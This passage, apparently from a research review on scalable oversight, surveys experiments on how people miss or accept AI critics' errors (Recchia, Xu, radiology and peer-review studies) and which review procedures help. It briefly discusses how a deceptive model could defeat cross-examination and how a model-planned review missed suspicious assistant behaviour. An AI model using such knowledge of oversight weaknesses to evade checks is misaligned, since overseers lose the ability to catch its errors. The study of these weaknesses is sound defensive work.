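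Errors tied to a particular step may also be a poor test of whether critics notice missing information, which they often don't. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all made by deleting information from a paper.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking AI-written clinical notes also struggle to notice missing information. It cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and did about as well with missing information as with factual mistakes. The tasks differ, so the comparison is tentative. But if people notice omissions as readily as other errors, they could add the most to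 a critique by looking for omissions, and would lose the most by relying on the critique to find them.

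## What happens when the model's verdict is wrong?

People often accept a wrong verdict, especially on questions they could not have answered themselves. In two experiments, people who knew that a model was sometimes wrong questioned it or researched its answers, but did no better than if they had accepted everything it said. Law students who could compare an assistant's verdicts with quotations from the court file did better, and caught most of its mistakes. When a model leaves something out, the reviewer has no verdict to check.

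Accepting a wrong verdict is a commission error. The experiments with CriticGPT and its predecessor suggest that reviewers accept some flaws that the model invented, but most of the evidence on wrong verdicts comes from studies of people judging a model's answers to questions.

### Questioning a model that is wrong a quarter of the time

In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. People first made their own guess, and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned a chatbot, GPT-3.5, before giving a final answer. The researchers warned them that it was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the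 model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

After these conversations, people were right 71% of the time. That is much better than 55%, but significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the direct answer every time. The published figures allow a rough breakdown:

| Model's direct answer | Number of cases | Person's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
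| Wrong | 192 | 72 (38%) |
| Right | 576 | about 473 (82%) |
| All | 768 | about 545 (71%) |

So people overturned 72 wrong answers but also rejected about 100 right ones.

Even the 72 cases overstate how well people caught mistakes. When Recchia and colleagues read these conversations, they found that the chatbot had given the right answer this time in 20 of them. In another 12, the person had learned nothing useful, clicked the wrong answer by accident, already known the answer or broken the rules by looking it up. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, in which someone got the chatbot to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent, or on one that is good at deceiving people.

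Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers, a one-round version of debate. This made them less inclined to follow the model. The odds they gave to its direct answer rose about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold for the other participants. When the direct answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were right significantly more often, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, they scored 73% against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate, however, because the model was right three times in four and trusting it usually helped.

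### Twenty minutes of research per question

People in the first experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. In the second, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, estimated how likely the answer was to be right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

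The research took roughly 1,700 hours in total. Freelancers scored 74% without the list and 73% with it, so they again did about as well as someone who accepted every answer. The list may have been poor help. Legal, medical and Lojban experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right.

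Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and the evidence is stronger when the search is better at catching wrong answers. Suppose that 75% of answers are right, and that a novice finds an apparent contradiction in 5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the novice finds none, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 75% to 80%. Suppose a specialist also finds one in 5% of the right answers, but in 90% of the wrong ones. If the specialist finds none, the chance rises to 97%. A novice who feels as sure as the specialist makes the same mistake as a reviewer who overestimates a critic's recall.

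If people interpret evidence correctly, it should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers. The rise in confidence is therefore a bad sign, but confirmation bias may not be the only cause. Questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also mislead people who search the web, because GPT-4 learned from much of the same material. Having people research the same 12 questions without seeing GPT-4's answer could test this.

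Ten people did research all 48 questions without any AI answers, and they scored 73%. With so few people, the true average could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. But if 73% is about right, seeing GPT-4's answers did little for accuracy, and it may have removed a useful warning. Suppose a person who is right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time work independently, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. On the other 38%, it would be close to a coin toss which of them was right, so those are the questions to send to a specialist. Someone who reads the model's answer first is more likely to end up agreeing with it, and then nobody learns which answers are doubtful. (In practice, people and models make some of the same errors, so agreement would be less reassuring than this.)

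### Did an earlier success depend on catching mistakes?

An older experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an AI assistant about two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants had too little time to read in full. On both, people with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the assistant helped.

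Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern was similar in a replication with a stronger model. This would make sense if people answered the question themselves when they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted what the assistant told them.

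Such a strategy can score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, even if no one catches a mistake. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. The person knows the answers to 40 and guesses the rest, while the assistant gets 70% right both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't.

| Who answers | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 55 |
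| Assistant alone | 70 |
| Person answers the 40 they know and accepts the assistant's answer to the other 60 | 82 |

The 12 extra right answers come from questions where the person knows the answer and the assistant gets it wrong. If a later assistant knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing. Similarly, a reviewer who keeps the bugs they recognise and accepts the critic's verdict on everything else would contribute less as critics improve.

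The number of messages is only indirect evidence, though. People probably talk longer about hard questions, and they would get more of those wrong whatever strategy they used. The explanation also doesn't fit the story questions, where the number of messages wasn't linked to accuracy. Participants could not have known those answers beforehand, yet with the assistant's help they did better than the assistant did alone. They could look at the story, so perhaps they checked some of the assistant's claims against it.

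### Showing people two possible answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on 1,886 questions, ranging from science problems to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Non-experts from an online pool answered the same questions. When one set that was too easy for the model is excluded, the model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so they had limited room to correct it.

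The researchers then concentrated on questions where the model was least confident. They showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The main results cover 122 questions:

| Model's own answer | People without the suggestions | People with the suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (not significant) |
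| All (122 questions) | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

With the suggestions, people did about as well as the model alone, which scored 37.7%. About two thirds of their improvement came from the questions the model got right.

Xu and colleagues see this as evidence of over-reliance, but that depends on the definition. If over-reliance means doing worse with the model's help than without it on questions the model gets wrong, the table shows none. People may even have done slightly better on those questions, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes right. However, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong, and only 22% of those answers were right. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right. The instructions allowed everyone to use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so the comparison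 is not strictly between people with and without AI.

The suggestions helped most when they made an answer quicker to verify, for instance by showing people what to look for in a long text. They sometimes did harm when the work was tedious. A careful person could work out a deeply nested logical expression alone, but it was tempting to accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the work.

In another version of the experiment, the model split each question into smaller ones, people answered those it was unsure about, and the model combined the results. On 17 transcripts where the question was whether an AI assistant had behaved suspiciously, none of the final answers was right, whereas the majority answer among unaided people had been right on 9. The model's smaller questions covered the surface topic of the conversations, such as gardening advice, and never whether the assistant was acting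 suspiciously. This faulty plan for the review produced an omission by directing people's attention away from the main question.

Across 306 transcripts of possible deception, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence would not have helped people decide when to overrule it.

### Law students who could check the quotations

The debt-collection experiment by Worledge and colleagues is the main evidence on the other side. Averaged across the seven legal requirements, law students were right about 88% of the time without the assistant and 94% with it. The assistant alone was right 93% of the time, and the assisted students' small lead over it could be chance.

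The assistant gave roughly 100 wrong recommendations across 204 case reviews, and the students using it caught most of them. For most requirements, they still accepted a few mistakes that students without the assistant would have avoided.

The students were new to this kind of case and had 80 minutes of training, which the researchers designed with a court attorney who specialises in such reviews. They had up to ten minutes per case. Court staff spend about four minutes but often have months of experience, so it is hard to predict whether they would catch more or fewer of the assistant's mistakes than the students did. The experiment also took place in a single four-hour session, so it cannot show whether people would become careless after months with an assistant that is usually right.

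Being able to check the assistant's quotations probably helped, as did the students' own skill. They were already good at the task without help, unlike most participants in the other experiments:

| Experiment | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, questioning a chatbot | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% (ten people) | 75% | 73–74% |
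| Xu and colleagues, low-confidence questions | 28% | 38% | 38% |
| Worledge and colleagues, court filings | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The online research experiment fits this pattern less neatly, since the ten people without AI answers did fairly well. But they needed 20 minutes per question, while the students could often check a recommendation by reading one passage.

### What two meta-analyses add

In the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), people working with AI scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, but made results worse when the AI was better.

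The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap between the two sets of studies. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

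These losses may look like automation bias, but when the AI is the better of the two, accepting its wrong answers cannot explain them. Someone who accepts every answer scores exactly what the AI scores:

accuracy with the AI = accuracy of the AI alone + share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

People who check an AI's answers end up less accurate than the AI only if they change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This happened in Recchia's first experiment, where they changed about 100 from right to wrong and 72 from wrong to right. People may accept too many wrong verdicts and reject too many right ones in the same experiment, because they have trouble telling the two apart. Urging them to be more sceptical would lead them to accept fewer wrong verdicts but probably reject more right ones.

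In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment by Beck and colleagues on emissions figures, participants who were sceptical of AI corrected more of the wrong suggestions but also changed more of the right ones. Overall, they were more accurate than participants who liked AI. A cash bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, perhaps because many participants never noticed the errors.

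### Why is a wrong claim easier to check than an omission?

When a critique omits a problem, the reviewer has to think of it unprompted, whereas a wrong claim gives the reviewer a specific place to look and a specific problem to look for.

A reviewer can often find a critic's false claims much faster than the flaws it missed. Suppose it takes three minutes to check a comment, one comment in five is false, and the check always reveals this. The reviewer will find a false claim every 15 minutes on average. In the earlier example, finding one flaw that a critic with 80% recall had missed took about 16 hours. These numbers are invented, and a missed flaw often does more harm than a false alarm, so the longer search may still be worthwhile if the reviewer has time.

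How easy a claim is to check depends on what the reviewer can see and what they know. Beck and colleagues included several kinds of wrong figure:

| What was wrong with the suggested figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

People could catch the first two kinds by comparing the figure with the table in front of them. To catch the last kind, they had to understand the rules shown on the same screen. Nobody extracted the figures without suggestions, so the 31% may mostly reflect how hard the rules were to apply, rather than how much the suggestions misled people. Either way, the result is the same for a reviewer who receives a wrong suggestion.

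Medical researchers have studied wrong verdicts for longer. In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of how common automation bias is, what influences it and what reduces it. In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, software misread heart tracings as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. They caught the error in the rest, which they could do by reading the tracing themselves. But wrong advice can badly mislead radiologists too, even though they have the image in front of them.

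People sometimes skip a check even when it is easy. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, participants made commission errors more often than omission errors (about 65% against 41%), even though commission errors were easier to avoid.

A verdict of "no problems found" is also as hard to check as an omission, because the only way to test it is to search the whole program. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This fits the mammogram experiment in which people missed more cancers after an explicit all-clear.

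A reviewer can check every claim in a model's long explanation and still miss that the verdict is wrong. Suppose a model concludes that a court should admit a piece of evidence and correctly describes three rules in favour, but leaves out a fourth that excludes it. A reviewer who looks up the three rules will find them described accurately, and may become more confident in the wrong conclusion. To catch the error, the reviewer has to look for a rule that the model never mentioned.

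## Are experts less affected?

Experts resist a machine's wrong claims better than beginners do, but they still accept many of them. It is unclear whether they also cope better with what a machine leaves out. In one eye-tracking experiment, breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience found 71% of a group of cancers without AI, but only 39% when using AI that had missed them. That experiment had no beginners for comparison.

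Expertise can mean skill at the task, knowledge of the model's weaknesses, or responsibility for the outcome. A senior engineer trying out a new critic model is skilled and responsible for the code, but doesn't know what the model tends to miss. A contractor who has checked a thousand of the model's comments may know its weaknesses well, yet be a mediocre programmer who never hears what happened to the code. Most studies sort people by years of experience, which mixes the three.

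### Skill at the task

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

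| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist correctly graded two or three of the 12 images with wrong suggestions, and a very experienced one graded five or six correctly. The very experienced radiologists did as well as the others when the AI's suggestion was right, so they were not simply more dismissive of it. They were better at telling which suggestions to reject, though they still misgraded more than half of the images with wrong suggestions.

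Nobody graded these images without a suggestion, so the table does not show how many of the 12 each group would have graded correctly without one. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez takes the experiment as evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how much it misleads them at work.

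Very experienced readers did even better with brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Each read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a normal loop in a blood vessel.

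| Radiologists (three per group) | Sure that the harmless spot was no aneurysm, without AI | Sure of this with AI | Time per scan, without AI | Time per scan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 228 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 157 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 154 seconds | 118 seconds |

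With AI, the inexperienced radiologists recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 without it. They also gained the most from the AI's correct marks, finding every aneurysm with AI and 69% without it. The very experienced radiologists found 94% without AI, so they had less to gain from trusting it.

Each group had only three people, so the complete resistance of the very experienced radiologists could reflect those three individuals. The kind of output they checked may also explain why they did better than their counterparts in the mammography experiment. The aneurysm software marked a particular spot, and a specialist can examine it and recognise a vessel loop. A suggested grade for a whole mammogram is harder to check. Similarly, a critic's comment on one line of a program is probably easier to check than its overall verdict on the program.

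Skill helps less when the machine supplies a number and there is nothing to check it against. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and value it. Everyone received the same information, except that the asking price was $65,900 for some and $83,900 for others. The agents' average valuations were $67,811 and $75,190. The gap between the valuations was therefore 41% of the gap between the asking prices:

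(75,190 − 67,811) / (83,900 − 65,900) = 0.41

The figure was 48% for students, who had no experience of valuing houses. An asking price normally carries some information about a house, but the researchers had set these prices themselves. Agents generally denied that the price had influenced them. By analogy, an experienced reviewer might reject a critic's invented bugs and still be swayed by its severity grades.

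### Knowledge of the machine

The mammography and aneurysm researchers began by showing readers correct output to build trust. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) instead gave four radiologists a one-page summary of the software's accuracy and common mistakes. The radiologists then acted as second readers for 220 women's mammograms, starting from marks left by either the AI or another radiologist.

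When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first than when a colleague had. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms more readily than a colleague's. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of its marks on harmless masses.

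This scepticism also led second readers to reject 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI. Pairs that started with the AI found 85.2% of cancers, while pairs that started with a radiologist found 90.7%, even though the AI and the radiologists had each found about 84% alone. Each arrangement included roughly 184 readings of a breast with cancer, so the 13 rejected marks amount to about 7 percentage points, enough to explain the gap.

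All four second readers had the summary, so the experiment cannot show whether having it made them more critical. The researchers randomly varied whether second readers knew who or what had read first. Knowing raised the odds of a correct final decision by roughly half, which suggests people judge a claim better when they know its source. But doctors do not always treat AI advice more critically than human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

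General training about AI may not be enough. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult language-model suggestions with errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than doctors who had the unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped somewhat. A reviewer might benefit more from knowing how a particular critic errs, for example that it often exaggerates problems with file handling and rarely notices a missing permission check.

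### Responsibility for the outcome

Professional pilots have all three kinds of expertise, and they still make both kinds of error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed roughly half the problems that the automation did not report. They also shut down a working engine after a false fire warning, although other instruments showed nothing wrong. Some later remembered seeing other signs of a fire, though there had been none.

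The researchers told some of the pilots that they would have to justify their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable. Dratsch suggests in Imaging Technology News (2023) making users feel accountable for their decisions as a safeguard. The pilots' results suggest that telling people they are accountable may not be enough to make them feel it.

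Responsibility can also push people towards the machine's answer. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a spot that the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because they might otherwise face legal trouble. Overruling a correct flag leaves a record of the mistake, so it is harder to excuse than missing a problem that the machine also missed. Fear of blame could therefore make a code reviewer spend more time on the critic's comments and less on the rest of the program.

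### Do experts keep searching where the machine finds nothing?

The eye-tracking experiment in *Automation bias in action* tested this most directly. Taib, Partridge and colleagues recorded the eye movements of ten readers from England's national breast-screening programme as they read 60 mammograms, with and without AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Detection of these cancers fell from 71% to 39% when readers had the AI, so a typical reader found about ten of the 14 alone but only five or six with it.

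AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, reports that readers' eyes settled less often and for less time on cases where the AI had missed a cancer. The older mammography studies left open whether readers fail to search an unmarked image or notice something and dismiss it. This result suggests that at least part of the loss in performance comes from searching less. The experiment was small, though, and the AI missed far more cancers than it would in practice.

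Other experienced people have had similar trouble with omissions, including the screening staff in the older studies and the developers who reviewed code with GPT-4's comments. But none of these studies compares experts with beginners on the same missed flaws, with and without the machine:

- The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested wrong grades and had no unaided readings.
- Kim, Schramm and colleagues included no scans in which the AI had missed an aneurysm and raised no false alarm, and did not assess the effect of misses.
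- Second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues overturned 193 of 394 false alarms but recovered only 20 of 52 missed cancers. These counts combine the AI's mistakes with those of human first readers, and the study was too small to compare second readers by experience.

The expert advantage is therefore reasonably well supported for wrong claims but untested for omissions. The aneurysm study gives some reason to doubt that it extends to omissions. The very experienced radiologists ignored the AI's false alarms, but they finished each scan 23% faster with the AI, and may have done so by searching less. Many readers also assumed that the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss. On the other hand, very experienced radiologists said that finding one aneurysm made them look harder for others, the opposite of satisfaction of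 search, though nobody tested whether they did.

Even a fair comparison of experts and beginners could give two answers, depending on whether it measures relative or absolute loss. Suppose that an expert working alone finds 70% of the flaws a critic missed and a beginner finds 40%, and that reading the critique first halves both figures. The expert still finds more flaws, 35% against 20%, but has lost 35 percentage points while the beginner has lost 20. An organisation that hires experts to find subtle flaws could therefore lose much of that benefit if they read the critique first.

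### Scientists reading AI-written reviews

Academic peer review is closer to critique-assisted oversight, because models write detailed criticisms and experts read them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and three AI models. The scientists judged 82–86% of each model's criticisms to be correct. The figure was 92% for the human reviewer they rated highest on each paper and 79% for the one they rated lowest.

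The scientists could evidently find fault with a critique, but they often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two scientists separately judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed about correctness 86% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. The published figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time, assuming both called about the same number wrong. Some of these disagreements may have been about clarity, because a criticism also had to be clearly stated to count as correct.

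The AI reviews also left out much of what human reviewers had raised:

| Human reviewers' criticisms | Also raised by one model | Also raised by at least one of three models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 46% |
| Those rated correct, significant and well supported | 36% | 59% |

Human reviewers also overlap little, with one typically raising only 26% of another's criticisms, but they add more variety. If the three models' reviews were independent, together they would have covered 1 − (1 − 0.27)³, or about 61%, of the human criticisms instead of 46%. A scientist who relied only on the three AI reviews would miss about 41% of the best human criticisms. The study does not show how many of these an expert would notice after reading the AI reviews, because the scientists judged criticisms rather than reviewing the papers afresh.

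*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Each of 22,977 papers received a labelled AI review and at least two human ones. In a voluntary survey, 49.4% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. In the same survey, 46.6% said it had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch.

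These answers count only the omissions that people noticed. A reviewer who stopped searching because of the AI review would have noticed fewer, and might have called that review complete. A separate test with planted errors gives a better idea of the system's recall. The system caught 64% of 783 errors, including 76% of those concerning a paper's technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning its significance.

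Only 13.8% of the committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The review gave no score or recommendation, which may have limited its influence. But people can be influenced without knowing it, as the estate agents apparently were.

The four-person study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* is much weaker evidence. After reading the same AI critique, three AI researchers and a doctoral student rated a paper 5 or 6, while the original ratings had ranged from 3 to 8. The study used a paper chosen partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so a new group would probably have disagreed less even without a critique. Also, 5 and 6 are adjacent on the rating scale, and two of the four participants never opened the paper. Because the study covered only one paper and had no new reviewers rate it without the critique, it cannot show whether the critique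 caused the agreement.

Some experts may have a model write their entire review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which AI-detection software had labelled 21% as fully AI-generated. The label does not measure how carefully a reviewer checked the text before submitting it. The researchers also ran a simulation with 60 papers, in which AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did. Experts who each rely on a model may therefore overlook the same flaws.

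### How do experts' working conditions differ from paid raters'?

Some of the apparent advantage of experts may come from having more time. The scientists who judged criticisms of *Nature*-family papers took a little over four hours per paper, or about seven minutes per criticism. The contractors who used CriticGPT took about 50 minutes for a typical review, and those who looked for flaws in summaries took about six minutes. But experts can also be rushed. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers took 25 seconds over a mammogram with no AI marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more.

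Experts can also check claims faster. Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check a critique with ten comments. An expert who needs one minute per comment has 50 minutes left to look for other flaws, while a rater who needs six minutes per comment has none. Experts could therefore catch more of the flaws the critique missed if they spend the spare time searching, but the very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study finished early instead.

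Reviewers who form a view before seeing the machine's output can compare the output with it. Experts may do this more often because they can assess a paper or a scan quickly, but whether they do also depends on the order in which they see the material. Kim, Schramm and colleagues told even their most experienced readers to look at the AI's marks before the original scan. Paid raters can also form a view first, by writing down a judgement before they open a critique.

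The feedback that professionals and paid raters get may differ less than one would expect. Estate agents eventually learn what a house sold for, but radiologists may not hear about a missed cancer until years later. Paid raters can improve with practice, though they may never learn what happened to the work they approved. Even someone who has used a critic for years may be very good at rejecting its invented bugs without knowing where it tends to miss real ones.

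## Which changes to the review procedure reduce the bias?

The most promising change is to have reviewers search before they see the critique, so that it can't discourage them from looking. In one experiment, experienced radiologists found 37.5% of the growths in bowel scans when they searched first, and 34.4% when they saw the software's marks from the start. Other changes make people less likely to accept a machine's wrong claims, but researchers have rarely tested whether they help people find problems the machine misses. None of the tests below used critiques that list the flaws in a long output.

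| Change | Effect on accepting wrong claims | Effect on finding what the machine missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show evidence without a verdict | No over-reliance in one large study | Untested | More time per item |
| Search first, see the machine's output second | Less acceptance | Small or unclear gains in radiology | A full search by the reviewer |
| Hear arguments for both sides | Less acceptance, but not always better accuracy | Untested | More to read |
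| Plant known flaws | Untested | Fewer misses in visual search without software | Making the flaws, and time spent on them |
| Train people on the machine's failures | More checking, fewer errors | No gain in one study | Training time |
| Hold people accountable | Less bias among students, no clear change among pilots | Same | Possibly more defensive decisions |
| Ask questions that force reflection | Less over-reliance | Untested | An extra step in each review |

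### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared different kinds of help for people judging whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

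The checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Unaided people did better than the checker on those 280, so the researchers looked for help that would improve people's accuracy there. They split paid raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the checker, and each of the others saw a different selection of its output.

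| What raters saw | Accuracy where the checker was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures. One chart in the paper puts the overall accuracy of unaided raters at 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the rest of that row.)

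Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points of accuracy where the checker was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better than that of unaided raters. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, while a verdict alone had no clear effect. Search results and quotations alone helped where the checker was right and did no harm where it was wrong. A quotation can be accurate and useful even if the checker drew the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see no conclusion have to reach their own.

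Supporting detail made a wrong verdict more harmful for specialists too. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, optometrists gave the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with an AI diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw which regions of the scan the AI had picked out. The study deliberately used ambiguous AI outputs, so these figures do not show how AI affects optometrists in general.

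Jain and colleagues also combined people with the checker. They kept the checker's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of human raters on the other 280 sentences (14.6% of the total). The combination was right 91.3% of the time when the raters saw search results and quotations and 89.3% when they worked unaided, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. On those 280 sentences, the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was right 84.5% of the time and the checker 60.5%. That 24-point difference adds about 3.5 points (0.146 × 24) to the overall score.

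In a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice, search results and quotations no longer helped significantly. The raters' unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen to 74.1%, and accuracy fell to 70.0% when they saw the checker's full output, including its confidence. Practice may also explain part of the difference between 91.3% and 89.3%, because the raters behind the higher score had more experience. With practised, unaided raters, the combination scored 90.3%, so most of the gain came from choosing which sentences to send to people.

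That works only if a model is less confident when it is wrong, which was not the case on the transcripts of possible deception that Xu and colleagues studied.

A critic could give the reviewer only evidence, such as a failing test or a relevant line of documentation, and let the reviewer decide whether there is a bug. This might reduce commission errors but take more time, since every form of help in the fact-checking experiment made raters slower. It is less likely to reduce omission errors, because the evidence still comes only from places where the critic looked. The researchers warned raters that the checker might leave out some of a sentence's claims, but did not separately count how often raters noticed these omissions.

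### Search first, critique second

A reviewer who searches the whole program before opening the critique can't skip a passage because the critic left no comment there. Afterwards, the reviewer checks the critic's comments and adds the correct ones to the list. If the reviewer keeps every correct comment in either order, searching first increases the share of flaws found by

(1 − r) × (h′ − u)

where h′ is the share of the critic's missed flaws that the reviewer would find unaided. The gain is largest when the critic misses many flaws and reading its list first does a lot of harm. It equals the loss estimated earlier for code review: up to 21 points with GPT-4's comments in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, who advised showing automated comments last, and 6 or 7 points with the best agent that Yang and colleagues tested.

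These estimates assume that the first search is as thorough as it would be if no critique followed. Reviewers who know that a critic will also check the program might put in less effort, which would reduce the gain.

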